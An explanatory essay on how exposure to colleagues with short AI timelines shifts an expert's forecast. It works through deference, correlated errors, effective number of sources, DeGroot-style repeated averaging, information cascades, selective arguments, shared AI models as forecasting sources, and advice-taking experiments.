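# How colleagues with short AI timelines change an expert's own forecast

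## Timeline forecasts and why colleagues' forecasts agree

An AI timeline is a person's forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. That level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. People with short timelines expect AI to reach it within a few years. Many of them work together, in AI companies and in the small research organisations around those companies. An expert who joins such a group regularly hears her colleagues' forecasts (called social exposure here), and after a while she may hold a forecast much like theirs.

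No known study has randomly assigned AI experts to colleagues with short timelines to test whether those colleagues change an expert's forecast and whether the change makes it better or worse. The evidence on AI timelines consists of surveys, debates and forecasters' own accounts. Theory and research on other kinds of forecasting apply only by analogy.

### What a timeline contains

A careful timeline is a probability distribution over years. Nadia, an invented university researcher, says she expects AGI in 2045. Her full forecast is a 10 per cent chance by 2031 (her 10th percentile), a 50 per cent chance by 2045 (her median) and a 90 per cent chance by 2095 (her 90th percentile). Her median is 14 years after the first date and 50 years before the last. Lopsided distributions like hers are natural for AGI forecasts, because AGI can't arrive before today but could take a very long time. When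 Nadia says only "2045", she leaves out nearly all of this information. A colleague with a median of 2035 might agree with her about most of the possibilities. A conversation could also double the probability she puts on the next three years while hardly moving her median.

The choice of milestone can change a forecast more than any conversation can. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two medians from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. It was 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour, meaning the point at which machines could take over every occupation, whether or not employers had adopted them. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen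 years even when the definition stays the same. The research group AI Impacts found evidence, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, that people have reported the task figure far more widely than the labour figure. Someone who learns what AI researchers think from casual conversation has therefore probably heard the earlier date.

Forecasters who work on very short horizons use other milestones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several that people conflate, including the time until AI takes over AI research, the time until some effect in the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A timeline is nearly meaningless without its milestone and the date it was given.

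### How far informed people differ

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, together with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them about a demanding form of AGI: a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent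 chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date, on the same condition, was 2047.

People can easily drop that condition when they repeat the number. For a forecaster with exactly the median expert's figures, the overall probability of AGI is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent, by 2065. Her unconditional median therefore falls between those years, later than the 2050 that would appear in a headline.

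Specialist forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expect much earlier dates, though some of those dates are for narrower milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" in mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that by November the group expected an AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

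Different milestones explain at most part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The median expert's answers on the panel imply about a 20 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.25) of a broadly comparable milestone by 2039. The six months between the two forecasts were eventful and may explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

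Agreement among the people closest to the technology doesn't settle the matter either. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Naam disputes forecasts of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own daily work show much less capability, and slower growth, than the benchmarks behind those forecasts.

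### Four reasons for agreement

Suppose Nadia leaves her university for an AI laboratory where the typical median forecast for AGI is 2029. Two years later, her median has fallen from 2045 to 2033. At least four things could have brought her forecast close to her colleagues' forecasts, and more than one may have done so.

Colleagues' forecasts may agree because they have seen the same evidence. When METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in late 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, several prominent forecasters revised their timelines within days. Lifland and colleagues name that report as the biggest influence on their own revision. Forecasts can move together like this without anyone copying anyone else, so Nadia might have shortened her timeline just as much at her old desk.

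Employees of AI companies, though, have some evidence that outsiders lack. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from a single jump, but that this argument fails once the companies' internal models are included. An employee who has used those models for months can have good grounds for a shorter timeline than an equally careful outsider.

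People who see the same evidence can still make different forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Two people can predict the same scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. If everyone in Nadia's laboratory sees the same scores and interprets them the same way, the scores alone don't explain why their interpretations match.

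Colleagues' forecasts may agree because of selection, meaning that people with similar views join the same groups, so the agreement comes before the contact. A researcher who expects nothing dramatic before 2080 has less reason to leave a secure post for a company that is trying to build AGI, and an employee who comes to think so has less reason to stay. A laboratory's average timeline can therefore shorten through hiring and departures, without anyone changing their mind. Selection may also have played a part in Nadia's case, even though she arrived with a median of 2045, because she may have applied after she began to doubt that figure. If so, her median was already falling before she met her new colleagues, and some of the fall would have happened without them.

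She may instead have learned from them. Informational influence is a change of view because a person thinks others know something. Nadia's colleagues have thought about the question for longer than she has, and it would be odd to give their conclusions no weight. Some forecasters openly give weight to other people's views. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* reports that everyone it tracked who revised a timeline between January and April 2026, including its author, moved it earlier. It treats other people's past revisions as useful information for revising the author's own timeline.

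Colleagues' forecasts may agree because they come from the same few people. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that people were treating one another's timelines as independent when most of them derived from perhaps the same ten people. He worried that groups whose members talk mostly to each other would converge "without good reason", and that everyone would become too confident. He included a survey to find out more. If twelve of Nadia's colleagues all took their dates from two forecasters, the effective number of sources, meaning the number of independent opinions that the twelve are worth, is nearer two. If she counts them as twelve, she will move her own forecast too far. Economists call it herding when forecasters move towards others' forecasts by more than the new information in those forecasts justifies. In an information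 cascade, people follow earlier choices and stop adding what they know themselves, so agreement among many people can depend on what the first few knew.

Finally, Nadia may not want to stand out. Normative influence is changing what one says or believes to fit in or avoid disapproval. She hears her colleagues laugh when a visitor mentions 2060, and the next time someone asks, she says "early thirties". At first only her statement has changed, but after a year of defending it to friends outside the laboratory, she may believe it. According to one reader who replied to Clarke, when nobody in a group takes a sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus seriously, its members may also respond to his arguments by moving further in the opposite direction.

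Experts also state timelines for reasons other than fitting in. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Colleagues therefore take a small risk if they treat every public date as a plain report of belief, though his acknowledgment doesn't prove that he overstates his forecast.

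All four explanations have limits, because colleagues often disagree. Sarma and colleagues report, as one of their key findings, that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### Deference and persuasion

Informational influence includes persuasion and deference, which feel similar to the person being influenced. Suppose a colleague explains to Nadia why a bottleneck she had counted on is unlikely to slow AI research. If she checks the reasoning, finds it sound and shortens her timeline, she has been persuaded. If she shortens it because the colleague is clever and has a median forecast of 2029, she is deferring, which means moving her forecast because of what someone else believes rather than the reasons they give.

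Because of this difference, she has two forecasts to keep track of. Her independent impression is the forecast she would give from the evidence and arguments alone, setting aside what others believe. Her all-things-considered forecast also weighs other people's views. The word "independent" is a little misleading, since an independent impression need not come from solitary thought. One contributor to the discussion under Clarke's post says that a person can and should absorb other people's arguments into her independent impression, to the extent that she finds them convincing.

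If Nadia's independent impression after two years is 2037, her colleagues' typical median is 2029, and she gives the two equal weight, her all-things-considered median is 2033. Averaging medians is crude, and a careful forecaster would combine the whole distributions. If she reports 2033 without saying how she got there, a listener who already knows the laboratory's view will count that view twice. If she also reports 2037 as her independent impression, the listener can see what she has added, which is the practical point of Clarke's advice to say whom one is deferring to.

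Another reader objected that updating on a colleague's arguments is much harder to separate from deferring to the colleague than this suggests. When someone gives you technical reasons for thinking AI is a certain number of years away, you may believe you are updating on the reasons when you are actually using them as an excuse to defer to the speaker. The arguments are also filtered before Nadia hears them. Her colleague may leave out the counterarguments, and where she works affects whether she has that conversation or one with a sceptic. She can therefore evaluate every argument she hears fairly and still end up with a lopsided view.

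The objection is strong, and it probably applies to most technical arguments about AGI, since few people can check every step. But it only makes the distinction a matter of degree. Nadia can ask herself whether she would have accepted the same argument from an anonymous stranger, and what observation would change her mind. If she understands why the bottleneck is weak, she can name results that would show it to be strong. If all she could do is go back and ask the colleague, she was mostly deferring. People will often answer such questions about themselves wrongly, and another of Clarke's readers remarks that independent impressions and all-things-considered forecasts tend to blend over time. After two years, Nadia may not know which part of her forecast of 2037 she worked out and which part she absorbed.

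### The question about cause

Her colleagues' effect on her forecast is the difference between her forecast now and the one she would have had with different colleagues and the same public evidence. The fall from 2045 to 2033 doesn't measure that effect, because the world changed too.

Write M(colleagues, evidence) for her median. Two values are known:

- M(university, evidence two years ago) = 2045
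- M(laboratory, evidence now) = 2033

The missing value is M(university, evidence now). If it were 2040, public news would account for five of the twelve years and the move to the laboratory for the other seven. Her independent impression is 2037, so three of those seven years would come from arguments and internal results she accepted, and four from deference, or from a wish to fit in that she mistakes for deference. If the missing value were 2033, her colleagues would have had no net effect, however much she talked with them.

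Nobody can observe that missing value, because Nadia did not stay. Her friends who remained at the university are the obvious stand-ins, but they may have chosen to stay for reasons connected with their timelines. That possibility is one of several statistical obstacles to telling the four explanations apart.

A seven-year effect would not show that the laboratory had distorted her judgement. Her colleagues would also have influenced her forecast if she had stayed at the university, where people might laugh at a median of 2030 and also lack some relevant information.

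## Theories of learning from colleagues

A competent colleague's forecast is evidence about when AGI will arrive, because it reflects results and arguments you haven't seen, even if she never explains them. Ignoring it would be the same kind of error as ignoring a benchmark result. Economists and statisticians have worked out how far such evidence should move a person and what errors people make in weighing it. They developed nearly all of this theory for other subjects, so it applies to AI timelines only by analogy.

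### The case for moving

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is a probability before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability after seeing it. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people with the same priors may therefore disagree before they compare forecasts, but not once their forecasts are common knowledge. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain that another person's opinion summarises everything that person knows, which is enough to remove any disagreement that comes from having different information.

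Cowen and Hanson also point out that Aumann's result depends on many strong assumptions. AI forecasters break most of them. Hearing a date over lunch doesn't make it common knowledge, and people don't always state the date they believe. Shared priors are the hardest assumption to meet, because two people would have to agree in advance on what every possible piece of evidence would mean.

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, show that two people who update correctly on the same long run of evidence will learn the truth and agree, provided they know how likely each piece of evidence would be under each possible answer. If they are unsure of those likelihoods, they can watch the same data forever and still disagree. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50 per cent for AGI by 2035 and then watch benchmark scores climb. One thinks such a climb had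 an 80 per cent chance of happening if AGI is near and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't, so she moves to 67 per cent. The other puts those chances at 80 and 75 per cent, and moves to 52. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree in this way about what benchmarks reveal, and telling each other their forecasts would not resolve it.

Aumann's theorem also leaves open where two people's forecasts should end up, and the midpoint is often wrong. Suppose Nadia and a colleague both start at 50 per cent for AGI by 2035. Her evidence takes her down to 20 per cent, and his independent evidence takes him down to 40. If they average their forecasts, both will say 30. But both sets of evidence count against AGI by 2035, so together they should take the forecast lower than either person's. Nadia can multiply her odds of 1 to 4 by his odds of 2 to 3, which gives 1 to 6, or about 14 per cent. One reader who replied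 to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggested using this multiplication as a standard for testing how people update on each other.

If Nadia and her colleague had seen the same evidence and interpreted it slightly differently, 30 per cent would be a sensible compromise and 14 per cent would be a bad mistake. Before she changes her forecast, she needs to know how much of the evidence behind his she has already used in her own.

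### How far to move

A standard way to combine forecasts of a date is to treat each one as a noisy measurement of the same quantity and weight it by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. If a colleague's typical error is half the size of yours, her forecast is four times as precise and gets four times the weight.

It makes sense to do this on the logarithm of the years remaining, because errors about dates tend to grow with distance. Someone who says 4 years might easily be off by 2, and someone who says 40 by 20, but those errors are about the same size on a log scale.

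Say you expect AGI in 20 years, and five colleagues, each as competent as you, all say 4. If all six errors are independent, each forecast gets a weight of one sixth:

(1/6) × ln 20 + (5/6) × ln 4 ≈ 1.65

This is the logarithm of about 5.2 years, so you should move almost all the way to your colleagues' forecast. If you then learn that all five took their date from the same report, you have only two forecasts to combine, yours and the report's. If the report is about as reliable as you are, each gets a weight of one half, and the combined forecast is the square root of 20 × 4, or about 8.9 years.

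The same calculations in plain years give 6.7 and 12 years, so averaging in logs gives short forecasts more influence. Colleagues' accuracy matters even more than how many there are. A single colleague whose errors are half the size of yours, and independent of them, would move your forecast to 5.5 years, nearly as far as five independent colleagues who are only as accurate as you.

### How many opinions five colleagues are worth

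Most real colleagues' errors fall between independent and identical. We can split each colleague's error into a part they all share, perhaps because they all rely on the same published model, and a part that is her own. The correlation r between two colleagues' errors is then the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared part.

Write v for the variance of one colleague's error. The sum of n errors has a variance made up of n terms of size v and n(n − 1) covariances of size rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

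v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the formula that Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, take from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. For the five colleagues who say 4 years, it gives these results:

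| Correlation between colleagues' errors | Effective number of sources | Weight on your own forecast | Your new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 1/6 | 5.2 years |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 3/8 | 7.3 years |
| 1 (one source, repeated) | 1 | 1/2 | 8.9 years |

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of colleagues counts as at most two independent ones, and even a thousand of them saying 4 years could not lower your forecast below about 6.8 years. Averaging removes each person's own errors but not the error they share. Clemen and Winkler found that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide are "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, summarized Clemen and Winkler as finding that an additional correlated expert usually contributes very little. *On the Wisdom of Crowds*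 (2025) reports the same pattern in real forecasts, where averaging over more professional economic forecasters improves accuracy, but the gains shrink sharply with each one added.

If you treat correlated colleagues as independent, you will also be too confident. The precisions of independent forecasts add up, so your forecast and those of five equally precise colleagues would together have six times the precision of one forecast. With a correlation of 0.5 among your colleagues, the combined precision is only 1 + 1.67 = 2.67 times that of one forecast. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the precision, so the correct interval is √(6/2.67) = 1.5 times as wide, in log units, as the one that assumes independence.

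Suppose each person's forecast is typically off by a factor of two. If you wrongly assume independence, your 80 per cent interval runs from 3.6 to 7.5 years, when it should run from 4.2 to 12.6. The correct forecast also gives an almost 50 per cent chance of more than 7.5 years, while the mistaken one gives 10 per cent.

This calculation assumes that your own error is independent of your colleagues' errors. If your error correlates with theirs at 0.5, just as theirs do with one another, then all six forecasts deserve equal weight and the combined forecast is again 5.2 years. But your interval should be 1.9 times as wide as it would be if all six errors were independent. When Nadia arrives at the laboratory, her forecast gets extra weight because she formed it elsewhere. After she has spent two years reading what her colleagues read, her forecast is less independent of theirs. She then has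 less reason to keep predicting a later date than they do, and she should be less certain of any date.

Nobody can measure r for AGI, because doing so requires many forecasts with known outcomes and AGI arrives at most once. Broomell and Budescu report correlations from other fields. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Earlier studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between judgements, but the formula uses correlations between errors. Two excellent forecasters' judgements will agree because both are right, even if their errors are unrelated. In the example, any r from 0.2 to 0.8 would put your forecast between 6.1 and 8.3 years, so even a rough guess at r is much better than assuming independence.

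Broomell and Budescu also model where the correlation comes from. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of the same indicators and adds some random error. The correlation between experts rises when the indicators move together and when the experts weight them similarly, and the first of these is central. For example, one forecaster might put two-thirds of her weight on benchmark scores and one-third on AI companies' revenue, while another does the reverse. If scores and revenue correlate at 0.8, and neither forecaster makes random errors, their forecasts will correlate at 0.98. They could disagree about which indicator matters more and still give nearly the same date. Each might then take the other's date as confirmation from someone with a different approach.

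An outsider can therefore contribute more than another insider. Broomell and Budescu describe the psychologist Robin Hogarth's result that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individual available. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a sixth colleague raises the effective number of sources from 1.67 to 1.71, while an equally competent outside forecaster with an independent error raises it to 2.67, an increase 21 times as large.

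Close agreement among experts can be a sign that their forecasts aren't independent. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, ten similar experts may provide the same information as two or three independent ones, and the narrow spread of their predictions can make the matter look more certain than it is. Five people who each tend to be wrong by a factor of two would almost never all independently forecast 4 years, so if they all give that number, they have probably talked to each other or read the same thing.

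A reader who replied to *When reporting AI timelines* described tracing one such agreement. In 2018, more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. He talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis. So the dozen opinions may have been worth little more than one. The reader adds that Hassabis was right, as AI passed the threshold about a year later. A forecast that rests on few independent sources has less support than it seems to have, but it can still be correct.

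### Hearing the same opinion again

Colleagues don't exchange forecasts once and then stop. They talk every week, and the same opinion keeps coming round. The statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple version of this process in 1974. Each person replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and those of the people she listens to, and then does it again with the same weights:

x_i(t + 1) = sum over j of T_ij × x_j(t)

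Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion. Each person's weights add up to one. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar explain that averaging this way is optimal in the first round if everyone starts with an independent, unbiased estimate with normally distributed error, and if the weights are proportional to the estimates' precision. In later rounds people should change their weights, because much of what they hear is no longer new, but in DeGroot's model the weights stay fixed.

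Suppose three colleagues forecast repeatedly. Ana always says 5 years, while Ben starts at 20 and Chloe at 40. In every round, Ben and Chloe each give Ana's forecast a weight of 0.3 and their own current forecast a weight of 0.7, again averaging in logs.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 5 | 13.2 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.0 | 10.2 |

After three rounds, Ben and Chloe forecast about 8.0 and 10.2 years, though nobody has produced any new evidence. If a weight of 0.3 was right for Ana's opinion, Ben should have stopped at 13.2 years. Instead, her share of his forecast rose from 30 per cent to 51 and then to 66, because he counted the same opinion three times. Ben's and Chloe's forecasts have also moved much closer together, although the two never spoke. Because Ana refuses to listen, she ends up with all the influence in DeGroot's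 model, whether she has excellent grounds for her 5 years or is just stubborn.

Ben's mistake is what DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call persuasion bias, the failure to allow for repetition in the information one receives. They show that this bias makes a person's influence on a group depend on how well connected she is as well as on how accurate she is. A forecaster who appears on many podcasts can therefore shift a field's opinion further than a better forecaster who talks to few people. *A Model of Persuasion* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2000) argues that people also overweight those they listen to, and so behave as though they had heard a representative sample of everyone with valuable information. Nadia would make this mistake if she treated the colleagues she talks to in the laboratory canteen as representative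 of the field.

In the 2003 model, people's opinions on many issues also come to line up along a single spectrum. If that happens with AI, people's views on timelines, the value of benchmarks and the danger of advanced systems would be correlated. A colleague's agreement with Nadia on all three would then be weaker evidence for her views than it seems, because the three agreements would not be independent.

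People can avoid double counting if they keep track of where information came from. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar describe a model in which people pass on everything they know and tag each piece of information, so that a listener can recognise repeats and not count them again. In conversations about timelines, people usually give a date such as 2029 without listing the people it came from, so a listener can't tell whether she has heard the same information before.

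DeGroot's rule can still lead a large group to the truth, and Jackson and Golub (2010) worked out the conditions in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. They define a person's influence as the weight of her starting opinion in the group's final consensus. As the group grows, its consensus converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. Otherwise her error stays in the consensus, however many others join.

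Their result for two-way conversations is that, if everyone weights the people they talk with equally, a person's influence is their number of connections divided by the total of everyone's connections. Suppose 100 researchers each talk with four of the others and with one famous forecaster. The forecaster has 100 connections and each researcher has five, so her influence is 100/600, or one sixth. Her influence would still be one sixth in a field of 10,000 researchers connected in the same way, so hiring more researchers would not reduce the effect of her errors. If her starting forecast is too short by a factor of four, the correct forecast will be about 26 per cent longer than the field's consensus.

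A small group can have the same effect. Jackson and Golub prove that a growing society fails to reach the truth if a group of limited size keeps at least a fixed share of everyone's attention, directly or through intermediaries. Clarke suspects that everyone's timelines come from about ten people, who would be such a group. Jackson and Golub also find that how quickly people reach consensus is unrelated to its accuracy, so a laboratory's quick agreement on 2029 is not evidence that the forecast is good.

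Even this result is optimistic about groups, because Jackson and Golub assume that everyone starts with an independent opinion that is right on average. If the researchers all start with the same bias, listening to many colleagues will still lead them to the wrong date.

Many newcomers have no timeline when they arrive. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019) extends DeGroot's model to groups in which only some people start with an opinion. In the extended model, a person's influence is roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear about the matter through her. In AI, whoever teaches the introductory course or writes the first essay that students read could therefore have a great deal of influence, even if specialists rarely cite her.

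### Information cascades

A group can lose information through repetition, and also when people choose in sequence and each person sees only the earlier choices. The economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the theory of this process in 1992.

In a hypothetical case, experts take turns answering yes or no to whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Each starts by putting the chance at 50 per cent. Each has a private piece of evidence that points to the correct answer 70 per cent of the time, and hears all the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

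1. The first expert has only her own evidence, which points to yes, so she says yes.
2. The second can work out what the first one saw. If his evidence also points to yes, he says yes. If it points to no, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin. Say that he answers yes.
3. The third has heard two yeses. The first certainly reflects evidence for yes, and the second probably does. Together they outweigh a single piece of evidence, so she says yes even if her own points to no.
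4. The fourth realises that the third would have said yes in any case, and so learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position that she was in, and he says yes too. So does everyone after him.

From the third expert onwards, nobody adds any information, so a hundred people may say yes based on what two people saw. With these numbers, the group ends up agreeing on the wrong answer about 25 per cent of the time, which is barely better than a single expert, who is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If all hundred had shared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

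Everyone in the row reasons correctly. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar stress that herding of this kind happens among fully rational people, each of whom does the best she can for herself and deprives those behind her of what she knew. Cascades are also fragile. Because so little evidence supports the agreement, one strong public result can overturn it. (Professionals may copy one another for career reasons too, which is a separate cause of herding.)

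The cascade model fits timeline forecasts imperfectly because forecasters can share more than a yes or no. In a cascade, the third expert says yes whatever her own evidence shows, so listeners can't tell what that evidence was. If she gave a probability instead, she would say about 88 per cent with favourable evidence and about 57 per cent with unfavourable evidence, and listeners could tell which she had. People who exchange reasons as well as numbers reveal still more. When Nadia moves her forecast from 2045 to 2037 and explains why she hasn't moved further, her colleagues learn something from her.

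Some decisions about AI are yes-or-no choices. A student who sees three friends leave their doctorates to work on AI safety learns what they chose, but perhaps not how unsure they were. The same thing happens when people share a whole distribution only as "short timelines". A milder kind of herding can occur even among people who talk freely. In the communication model that Acemoglu and Ozdaglar present, well-connected people may make up their minds early because waiting has drawbacks, and the rest may follow them before everyone's information has spread, so the group reaches a consensus without some of that information.

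### Arguments that favour the circle's view

Exchanging reasons protects against information cascades only if the reasons shared are a fair sample of those available. Even honest colleagues filter the arguments they share, because they find arguments for their own view more interesting, remember them better and expect a warmer response to them.

Hearing more arguments from one side can shift a forecast substantially. Suppose there are 20 equally strong arguments about whether AGI will arrive by 2035, ten on each side, and each should shift a listener's odds by a factor of 1.25 towards its side. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and hears all 20 will end at 50 per cent. Nadia also starts at 50 per cent, but at the laboratory she hears eight of the arguments for early arrival and two of those against. She judges each one correctly. The two against cancel two of the eight, and the remaining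 six multiply her odds by 1.25 to the sixth power, or about 3.8, which brings her to 79 per cent.

An expert who hears ten arguments from her colleagues goes wrong if she treats them as all the arguments there are, and checking each one more carefully wouldn't help. If she knew that her colleagues would raise eight arguments on one side and two on the other whatever the truth was, she could ignore the count. But she doesn't know how strongly her colleagues filter the arguments she hears. She can partly make up for this by looking for the best arguments on the other side from people who believe them, because a colleague's summary of the sceptics' case has been through the same filter.

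The filter can also make colleagues' agreement look like independent reasoning. If five people hear the same eight arguments and each works through them alone, they will reach similar forecasts without deferring to each other. Their errors will still be highly correlated, because the arguments they didn't hear would have moved all five forecasts in the same direction.

All these mechanisms can push a forecast towards long timelines just as well. In the reverse of the first example, you expect AGI in 4 years and five colleagues say 20. If you treat their forecasts as independent, yours moves to 15.3 years. If you assume a correlation of 0.5, it moves to 10.9, and if you treat them as one repeated source, it moves to 8.9. Ana could be a famous sceptic whose forecast never changes from 60 years and whose students come to see her every week. University colleagues can trade stories about earlier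 AI booms that ended in disappointment, and leave out the predictions that researchers were too cautious to make.

### Consulting the same AI models

AI models now also give forecasters in different social circles a common source. Many people consult one before settling on a view, and a few companies make most of the models they use.

A shared source can make each forecaster more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. Suppose five forecasters have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, and each averages her own estimate with the answer from the same model, whose error also has a variance of 1 and is independent of theirs. The variance of each forecaster's error falls to 0.5, but any two of their errors now correlate at 0.5. As a result, the variance of the group's average rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The same arithmetic applies if the shared source is a respected colleague.

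Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies, GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He calculated each model's errors by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from its probability. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula for the effective number of sources, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.18 independent ones, though Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3.

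The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how far the models share faulty reasoning. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction, so some correlation would appear even among forecasters who reasoned well and independently. Spiro compares his figure with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but he took that range from earlier research rather than measuring it on the same questions. The models are also several generations old, and none of the results concern the date of AGI.

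Spiro found no sign that Metaculus forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. He looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards what eventually happened, and once he allowed for that, he detected no additional effect from the models' answers. His test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. It also covered only the first months after the launch, when far fewer people used such models, and the forecasters he studied were much more accurate than the models.

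The models may share errors with people even if nobody copies the models. Before ChatGPT existed, Metaculus forecasters tended to go wrong on the same kinds of question as the models later did. On technology questions, both groups overestimated the probability of events by about 25 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests that the models learned these habits from human writing. His comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on five categories of question and includes only 16 technology questions from before ChatGPT. But if he is right, an expert who asks a model to check her colleagues' timeline may get back a version of what people like them have already written.

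## Laboratory experiments on seeing other people's estimates

To measure how far one person's estimate moves another's, psychologists ask a participant for a number, show them someone else's and then ask for a final answer. The researchers decide whose number each participant sees, so selection can't explain the change, although it might in Nadia's case. The experiments below used questions on subjects such as history and geography, so they bear on AI timelines only by analogy.

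### How much weight people give advice

The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. One sample question in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) is when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose your first answer is 1905, an adviser says 1830, and you change your answer to 1885. You have moved 20 of the 75 years between the two answers, so the weight is 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so the midpoint of the two answers would have been more accurate.

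Yaniv asked 30 undergraduates 15 questions of this kind and paid them a bonus for accurate final answers. Each piece of advice came from another student, chosen at random. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, so equal weights would have been reasonable. But participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already found this tendency to favour one's own estimates, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice.

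Even this small movement cut the average error in Yaniv's experiment from 56 years to 45. Weighting the advice better would have helped much less. Yaniv calculated that if participants had given the advice a further 0.17 of weight on every question, close to the best average weight, their errors would have shrunk by only another 3 to 6 per cent.

An average weight of 0.27 could mean that most people move about a quarter of the way towards the adviser's estimate, but it would also result if 73 people in a hundred kept their own answer and 27 adopted the adviser's. According to Soll and Larrick (2009), people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them. Yaniv's results look like a mixture of these responses, with a weight of about 0.3 or less in 58 per cent of the answers and about 0.7 or more in 22 per cent. A modest average effect of colleagues on timelines could likewise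 come from many experts who hardly move and a few who adopt their colleagues' view.

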